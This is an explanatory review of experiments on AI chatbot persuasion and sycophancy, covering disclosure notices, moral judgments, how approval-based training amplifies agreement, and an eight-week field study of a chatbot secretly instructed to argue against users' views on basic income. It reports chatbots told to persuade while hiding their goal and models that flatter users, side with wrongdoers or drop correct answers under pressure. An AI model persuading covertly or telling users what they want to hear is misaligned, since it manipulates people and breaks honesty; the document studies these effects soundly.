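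The results for short replies don't fit well with the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. Short replies contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the baseline. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the British political experiments, cutting eight or nine of them should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, belief fell slightly further than in the baseline, and the interval for the difference excludes a reduction that large. The two studies counted claims differently, which limits the comparison. But the number of claims may also matter less for conspiracy beliefs, because someone who holds one for a particular reason may need only the fact that answers it, whereas an opinion on housing or taxation may depend on many considerations.

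In the second experiment, 903 people either had the full conversation, read a single message tailored to their theory, or had the placebo chat. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the single message. After adjusting for the placebo group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), slightly more than the two-thirds found for an untailored message on British political issues.

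Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people whose trust was well below average lowered their belief by almost 11 points more than comparable people in the control groups.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Two other studies contradict one row of that table. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added no new information. Attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions,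 including the side it would take and an order to conceal its goal.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a reduction of the same size in two American experiments. They warned participants that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue, but did not describe the particular chatbot. The warning barely changed people's general trust in AI.

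| | Costello and colleagues | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 60 British policy issues | Housing, and 15 American political questions |
| What people learned | The AI would try to change their minds | The chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal | AI can be told to persuade and may be selective |
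| People | 465 Americans in the two groups compared | 1,500 British adults | 3,208 Americans |
| Shift without the notice | 10.9 points | 12.6 points | About 8.4 points |
| Reduction (95% interval) | 16% (−23% to 56%) | 54% (35% to 73%) | 48% (37% to 60%) |

The percentages for the first two studies are rough calculations from the published figures. The conflict is less sharp than it looks. The conspiracy study did not establish that disclosure has no effect, and its interval just includes a reduction by half. The 38-point gap between 16% and 54% has a margin of error of about 44 points, so chance alone could explain it. Still, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that disclosure left at least half of the effect intact, so a real difference is quite likely.

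Nationality is an unlikely explanation, because Orchinik and Rand recruited Americans from the same online panel as the conspiracy study and still found a large reduction. The wording of the notices may matter more, since people in the conspiracy study learned that the AI had a goal, while the other notices also suggested that it might mislead them. Mentioning that the AI was told to conceal its goal can't be essential, though, because the general warning left that out and worked about as well. Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

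The topic is the most plausible explanation. Most political issues have reasonable arguments on both sides. Someone who hears three good arguments for a tariff from a source she thinks is balanced may conclude that the case for it is strong. If she learns that the source would have presented only favourable arguments whatever the facts, the same three arguments give her less reason to think so, even if they are all true. By contrast, a rod in the flag on the moon explains why it seemed to wave, regardless of who points it out. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

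A reduction was also easier to find in the British study because the researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive before. However, the notice reduced persuasion in both the more and the less persuadable halves of those issues. To settle the question, researchers could randomly give the same notice to people discussing either a conspiracy theory or a policy. If disclosure cuts an 11-point effect by 16% on one topic and 50% on the other, and ratings vary as much as in the conspiracy study, they would need nearly 1,000 people in each of four groups.

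By contrast, warnings about biased autocomplete had no detectable effect on people's opinions. People can discount a chatbot's argument as someone else's, but this is harder once they have included it in their own essay.

### Moral judgments

A much smaller experiment suggests that chatbots can also shift moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. They rated all the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

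| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The paper says the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The figures in the table come from the 26 people who gave at least one rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

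A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings, like strong conspiracy beliefs, would tend to move towards the average when people were asked again, even without persuasion. Suppose the average rating is 6 and two ratings of the same scenario correlate at 0.8. Scenarios first rated 7.5 would then average 7.2 the second time, and those first rated 3.2 would average about 3.8. That would account for most of the immediate shift towards leniency and almost half of the shift towards strictness.

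The neutral conversations do not fully solve this problem, because their average combines scenarios with high and low first ratings, whose drifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The researchers say that additional analyses rule out this explanation. A simpler remedy would be to choose the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario, regardless of the first rating, and compare the two directions.

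The standardized effects, from 0.7 to more than 2 SD, also exaggerate the size of the shifts. Sorting the scenarios into high and low first ratings leaves little variation within each group, which inflates any effect measured in SD units. In raw points, the immediate shifts were 1.25 towards strictness and 0.4 towards leniency, out of a possible 8.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but people can recognise that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was also inconsistent, as we might expect if the conversations changed views of particular acts more than underlying values.

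### How long the shift lasts

Studies that contacted people again disagree about how much of the effect survives.

| Topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Political issues, AI compared with expert humans | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
| Benefits of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
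| Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All |

The 36% and 42% come from two conversations in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The social media row comes from a separate test during preparations for the eight-week field experiment. In that test, a conversation about social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later.

Political effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost about 60% of its remaining size every month, only 1% would be left after five months, but the later study found that 15% remained. The two studies used different models and issues, but the pattern would fit an effect with a large temporary part and a smaller lasting one.

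Conspiracy beliefs may recover less than political views because people don't often hear new arguments for a particular theory, whereas news and friends keep supplying arguments on both sides of a political issue. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could do so by sending some participants new arguments for their old view a few weeks after the conversation and checking whether they return to it.

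### Persuasion compared with interviewer and mode effects

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites the November 2026 release of the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg. The review covers randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

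The table compares this and other persuasion effects with influences on survey answers. The telephone and web figures are based on the assumption that people split evenly on a yes-or-no question.

| Source of the difference | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One interviewer's typical deviation, at ρ = 0.01 | 0.10 SD |
| Telephone or web form, average of Pew's 60 questions | 0.11 SD |
| British political conversation with AI, after a month | 0.13 to 0.15 SD |
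| AI interview before the immigration question | 0.18 SD |
| Telephone or web form, largest of Pew's 60 gaps | 0.36 SD |
| British political conversation with AI, immediately | 0.36 SD |
| Conversation against a conspiracy theory, average of nine trials | 0.45 SD |

Right after a conversation, a chatbot's attempt to persuade shifts people's answers about three times as much as switching a survey from telephone to web form typically does. A month later, the two effects are about the same size. However, a change of format can shift answers to a single sensitive question as much as nine minutes of argument from a chatbot.

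The comparison is loose partly because the numbers measure different things. A mode effect has a direction and applies to everyone who answers in a given format, and every survey has to use some format. The interviewer figure is a typical distance from the average, in either direction. The persuasion figures describe people who had one conversation about one issue, usually with a chatbot that researchers had told to be as convincing as possible, and most people never have such a conversation.

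Expressing effects in standard deviations doesn't make the studies fully comparable either. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues report a 13-point difference as an effect of 0.88 SD, almost twice the average of the nine trials. They divided by the spread of first ratings, which was narrow because all participants had started at 50 or above. Dividing by the wider spread of final ratings in their first experiment instead gives about 0.53 SD. Effect sizes also vary within a single topic. An openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD among users of the field experiment's chatbot, but by 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on the model, in a separate test on Prolific.

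The researchers also converted the 0.36 SD shift on basic income to a yes-or-no answer, which allows a more direct comparison with Pew's experiment. The shift was equivalent to 21 percentage points on whether people supported payments of $1,500 a month, slightly more than Pew's largest gap between telephone and web answers, which was 18 points. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, which is partly why the researchers chose it. Pew's questions covered many subjects, including people's own families and finances, on which a chatbot would be much less able to persuade them.

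## Chatbots that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces whatever each user already thinks, unlike a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of excessive agreement, with a user's factual claims, with their judgments and with their feelings. A chatbot may show one kind without the others. For example, it may correct a man's figure for last year's inflation but still assure him that he was right to shout at his brother in an argument about it.

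### Why training on approval favours agreement

Developers refine most chatbots partly with human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score, called a reward. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards. If people tend to pick replies that agree with the user, agreement raises the reward. Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). According to the same paper, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

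Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can magnify a mild preference. In the standard idealised model of this training,

**new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)**

where r is the reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model would have agreed with it 30% of the time. Raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 2, agreeing replies gain a factor of e¹, or 2.72, over corrections, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, the same training would raise that to just 2.7%. A model that is already sure of its answer is therefore much less affected.

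Shapira and colleagues found in computational tests that rewards often favoured agreeing with the user, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse.

Approval may not be the only reason chatbots agree with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or may continue a conversation in the direction the user has set.

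### What an average hides

Suppose half of a sample supports tariffs and half opposes them, as measured on the seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint. One chatbot argues for tariffs and moves everyone up by half a point. Another agrees with each user and moves everyone half a point further from the midpoint.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average answer | Average distance from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
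| Before | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After a chatbot that argues for tariffs | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| After a chatbot that agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Both chatbots have moved every person by the same amount. A researcher who compares average answers will detect only the first, and one who compares distances from the midpoint will detect only the second. The second researcher is measuring the change in extremity:

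**change in extremity = |answer after − 4| − |answer before − 4|**

Alternatively, she can count movement in the direction of a person's initial leaning as positive and movement against it as negative. The two measures differ when somebody changes sides. A person who goes from 3 to 5 is as extreme as before, but has moved two points against their initial leaning. People who start at 4 have no leaning, and any move they make counts as greater extremity.

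Either measure needs a comparison group, because extreme first answers tend to drift back towards the average anyway. With such a group, the researcher can also ask only which way people lean at the start, take one final answer, and calculate

**change in gap = (supporters − opponents, after the chat) − (supporters − opponents, without it)**

In the example, the agreeing chatbot widens the gap by one point and the arguing one leaves it unchanged. The change in the gap is the sum of the movement on both sides, so the typical person who used the agreeing chatbot has moved only half a point.

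### How true examples can mislead

A chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths show this for a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. She tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her an example chosen to fit it. Her only mistake is to treat the example as a random draw from the world.

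They use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Suppose a user gives a 60% chance to a narrower rule, "even numbers going up by two", and 40% to the true one. Suppose also that 100 possible sequences fit the true rule, and only 10 of those fit the narrow one. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If it had picked a sequence at random, this one would have had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the true rule, so her new belief in the narrow rule is

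**(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.94**

But the chatbot would have offered a sequence like this whichever rule was correct, so she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 60%. A random sequence of even numbers would have violated the narrow rule nine times out of ten, and when it did, she would have abandoned the rule immediately.

An average would not show this effect either. Imagine 100 such users, of whom 60 propose the narrow rule and 40 the true one, and each gets an example that fits her own proposal. The first 60 all become 94% confident in the narrow rule. Of the other 40, four get a sequence that fits both rules and also rise to 94%, while the remaining 36 drop to 0%. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 60%, though every user is now nearly certain of one rule or the other. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result that the average does not change.

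*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an explainer from the United Nations University, describes a related model in which the user's ideas also grow bolder. Each time the chatbot approves an idea, the user becomes more confident and proposes a stronger version, which the chatbot then approves.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, under instructions that differed by group.

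| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers at random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose AI had instructions to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

The results for confidence are much clearer than those for discovery, where the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be due to chance. The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule,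 the success rate with random sequences would still be about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm guesses. But for rule discovery, they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's success rate. It is odd that deliberately contradicting people helped less than giving them random numbers. One possible reason is that a sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "going up by two" but still suggests that the numbers rise in equal steps.

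### Quarrels with other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is a study of chatbots that approve of what the user did. Nobody can look up whether such approval is right, for example when the user walked out of a family dinner.

The researchers first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts. Some came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of actions involving things like deception or forgery. On general requests for advice, they approved 48 percentage points more often than people did. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average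 of these three numbers. All of these rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were most of the replies to general requests for advice.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of approval. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between approval and disapproval, with 95% intervals.

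| Experiment | People | "In the right" | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In the live chat, the effects were about 0.6 SD on feeling right and 0.25 SD on willingness to repair, by a rough calculation from the intervals. These effects were smaller than those for imagined conflicts, as we might expect when people know the other person and have had time to make up their minds. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source detectably changed these judgments. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving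 one.

An ordinary average works here because each participant judged her own side of the quarrel, so agreement moved everybody's rating in the same direction.

The experiments can't show how people would have felt without any advice. In the live chat, people's ratings of how right they were averaged about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have given themselves 5.2 anyway, approval had no effect and the whole difference came from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that rated the conflict without a chat would have avoided that problem.

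All of these ratings followed a single exchange. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support, but over time they found dealing with other people harder work and less rewarding.

### Political opinions

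Rathje, Ye and colleagues did include people who didn't discuss the issues being studied. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports their three experiments with 3,285 Americans on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first two, people talked to a chatbot told to validate their views, one told to question them, one with no special instructions, or one that chatted about dogs and cats (Hedrih, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 2026).

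*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the comparison group. A chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that supplied facts for the user's side made attitudes more extreme than chatbots that supplied facts against it. When the researchers removed the facts, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots no longer differed in their effect on attitudes. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. This fits the number puzzle, where true but selected examples misled people, and the conspiracy experiments, where an AI that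 argued without facts lost most of its effect.

Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People rarely correct for a bias they haven't noticed, so one-sided facts from an agreeable chatbot are harder to discount.

### Thirty decisions

The largest test comparing an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot produced the opposite of the result most researchers expected. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, investing in shares and judging a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after chatting with an AI for about three minutes. Their opening message to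 the AI stated their leaning unless they edited it out.

One version of the AI had instructions meant to imitate a consumer product such as ChatGPT, and it was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given consideration to a user whose leaning that consideration supported than to a user leaning the other way. The second version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%.

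Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 SD apart. The ordinary AI narrowed this gap by 0.22 SD (interval 0.15 to 0.28). Because both sides moved, the typical person shifted by only about 0.11 SD, which is about the typical difference between telephone and web survey answers. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by just 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled the narrowing effect of the conversation but did not widen the gap beyond its level without a chat.

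The narrowing appeared in 25 of the 30 tasks, though it was often too small to be clear in a single task. Three tasks offered only two options, so people who had chosen one could move only towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13 SD, so its exact size is less certain than its direction.

A demand effect is an unlikely explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI to widen the gap. Participants who tried to guess the study's purpose would probably have expected the same. Many of the tasks also paid real money.

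Useful information seems to have caused much of the narrowing. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary AI came 0.12 SD closer to it. Choices converged more when the AI raised more opposing considerations and stated more facts, but the chat's length made no difference. These last comparisons are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomise what came up in each conversation.

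### Whether the findings conflict

The studies differ most in what they compared the agreeable AI with.

| | Task | Comparison | Ordinary AI | AI told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Finding a number rule | Other ways of choosing examples | More confident, few found the rule | Much the same |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | AI that disapproved | Not tested separately | Felt more in the right, less willing to repair |
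| Rathje and colleagues | Divisive political issues | Chat about pets | No clear change in extremity | 2.68 points more extreme |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | No chat | Gap 0.22 SD narrower | No clear change |

Only the last two studies can show whether people would have been better off without the conversation. Their results for an ordinary chatbot are compatible, since neither found that it made people more extreme. Cheng and colleagues matched the sycophancy of their live chatbot to that of leading products, but they compared it with disapproval. A chatbot could therefore leave people more convinced than a critic would and still bring them closer together than no advice would.

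The difference for chatbots told to agree does seem to be real. If political ratings have an SD of about 26 points, as in the British persuasion experiments, a shift of 2.68 points is about 0.10 SD. The interval in the decision experiment rules out an outward shift of more than about 0.02 SD per person.

The topic is one plausible reason. People can learn something new from a three-minute chat about a tax bill, whichever way they lean. Most Americans have already heard the main arguments about abortion, so a chatbot can offer less new information to bring the two sides closer. A chatbot that hears only one person's account of a quarrel has even less to offer, because it doesn't know what the other person would say. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other tasks, but dividing $3 with a stranger is very different from a quarrel with a sister.

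How selectively the AI presents evidence also matters. In the number puzzle, the AI told to confirm guesses offered only sequences that fitted them, and participants had no other source of examples. In the decision experiment, nearly two in five of the considerations the ordinary AI raised went against the user's leaning.

Users' expectations may also explain part of the difference. Suppose a chatbot approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, and a user thinks her plan has an even chance of being good. If she knows how easily the chatbot approves, its approval raises her estimate only to 60%, and its disapproval lowers it to 20%. Across many such users, the average estimate stays at 50%, which is correct. If she instead assumes that the chatbot approves only 10% of bad plans, its approval raises her estimate to 90%. If every user assumed this, their average estimate would be 70%, although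 only half of the plans are good.

Batista and Griffiths model a user who trusts the chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann model one who discounts its agreement. In the decision experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than people who used it less, as we would expect if experience teaches people to discount. This is weak evidence, because regular users may also be better at getting useful answers. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling a random half of participants how often the chatbot agrees with people on each side.

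### What people think of a chatbot that disagrees

If people rate chatbots higher for agreeing with them, training on those ratings will tend to preserve the agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an approving AI more than a disapproving one and were about 13% more willing to use it again, but few products disapprove of their users by default.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared more degrees of agreement. They had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In a separate test, they measured how often each version ended with the correct answer to a factual question after a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong one.

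| Version | Correct under pressure | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points less respectful than the ordinary one, 0.6 points less satisfying and 0.5 points less trustworthy. They rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. Similarly, people in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing, but not higher for agreeing more than chatbots already do. That may be why Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 102 other models they tested favoured the user's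 side, but that sycophancy had not risen since 2024.

The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions, but the direction of the changes may have differed. Discussions with the objective version moved people away from neutral 19% of the time and ended in some other change 17% of the time, compared with 28% and 9% for the ordinary version. The difference between 19% and 28% is only suggestive because its margin of error is at least 10 points. The movement away from neutral resembles the more extreme answers that followed AI interviews about immigration, but this study had no group without a chat for comparison. The fall in confidence is better evidence that the objective version made some people reconsider.

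In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants' views shifted their opinions more than one that reinforced their views, even though they trusted the opposing chatbot less. Participants who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot then agreed more with the next person they talked to online.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. Tone can affect what people notice. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants were less likely to recognise a chatbot's stance correctly when it disagreed with them, especially if it appeared to be on their own political side. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement less obvious. Researchers could separate the two explanations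 by varying agreement and warmth independently, so that some people talk to a friendly chatbot that disagrees with them and others to a curt one that agrees. They could then compare both the ratings and the change in opinion.

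## What reaches people in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments on persuasion and sycophancy, researchers chose the topics and paid people to discuss them with a chatbot. Outside a study, a chatbot that favours tariffs can sway only the people who end up talking to it about tariffs. Its effect on a whole population therefore depends on two things:

**average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached**

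If a conversation shifts opinions by 0.36 SD and 2% of a chatbot's users have one like it in a year, the average shift across all users is about 0.007 SD. That is roughly a fifteenth of the typical difference between telephone and web survey answers. This estimate leaves out anything the 2% pass on to friends and family.

### A field experiment on basic income

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured both parts of the formula. In summer 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform had web search, voice and other features of a commercial product, and people could import their preferences from the AI they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks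 such as planning trips, so that they would get used to the chatbot and come to trust it.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against whatever view they had held at the start on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody with no conditions. It could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, as in a chat about jobs or automation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a placebo chat about autumn.

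Velez and his colleagues expected the hidden instruction to reach nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. So they added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many would have taken another 11 weeks.

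The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. People in that group had about 65 conversations each, so if every conversation had had the same 3.4% chance, 89% of them would have seen a mention (1 − 0.966⁶⁵). The real figure was much lower because some people often talk to a chatbot about money and work, where basic income can come up, while others hardly ever do.

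### Why the effect was so small

Views in the covert group moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. On support for payments of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point, give or take 2.7. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no shift.

This estimate is uncertain, but it is unusually precise for a study of 2,566 people. The researchers had asked about basic income up to six times before the hidden instruction began, and adjusting for those answers and other characteristics cut the standard error from roughly 0.04 to 0.018 SD. Without the adjustment, they would have needed four or five times as many participants for the same precision.

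Being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the average effect on those people, so the formula becomes

**0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068**

If the people who received the covert arguments had moved as far as people did after the open argument, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. Low exposure therefore only halves the effect. The rest of the gap, a factor of about five, arises because the covert arguments had so little effect on the people who received them. Even the top of the interval for those people, 0.136 SD, is far below 0.36 SD.

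The division assumes that the instruction affected only the people who saw the full arguments. Others saw only hedged mentions of basic income, and if those mentions also affected them, the effect of the full arguments was even smaller.

The brevity of the covert arguments is one likely reason for their weak effect. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing is another likely reason, because people rated the policy straight after the open argument, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. In this subgroup, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 SD. Membership in the subgroup depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison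 is only suggestive, but it is consistent with other political studies in which effects faded over time.

Fading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD had shrunk to about 40% of its original size in a month, as in the British experiments, it would still have been 0.14 SD, twice the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the covert effect proved so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

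A pilot on the same platform helps separate secrecy from exposure. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise social media's effects on mental health, and compared them with people whose chatbot gave both sides.

| Conversation | Who chose the topic | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument about basic income | Researchers | 0.36 SD |
| Covert argument about social media | Researchers | 0.17 SD |
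| Covert argument about basic income, people who received it | Participants | 0.068 SD |
| Covert argument about basic income, whole group | Participants | 0.034 SD |

The rows cover different topics, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, a covert argument could clearly influence people when the whole conversation was about its subject. The pilot's effect faded from 0.17 SD to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, which was too small to detect.

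It is less clear than the paper suggests whether repeated conversations persuade people more. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings to bring up basic income had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, and were no more persuaded. But if each conversation added the same small amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, a difference that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

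### What participants noticed

The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 SD higher on bias. Both differences are small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, but each is more than three times the shift in views on basic income. After the open argument, the same two ratings were 1.55 and 1.28 SD higher than after the placebo chat.

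People in the covert group were also slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it (0.11 SD on each). Velez and his colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers by secretly persuading them. That is plausible, but the evidence is about intentions. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others, but everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so we can't tell from the message counts who would have left an unpaid service. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

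The payments and added features probably created more openings than ordinary use would. Basic income was also an easy target, partly because politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on abortion or immigration.

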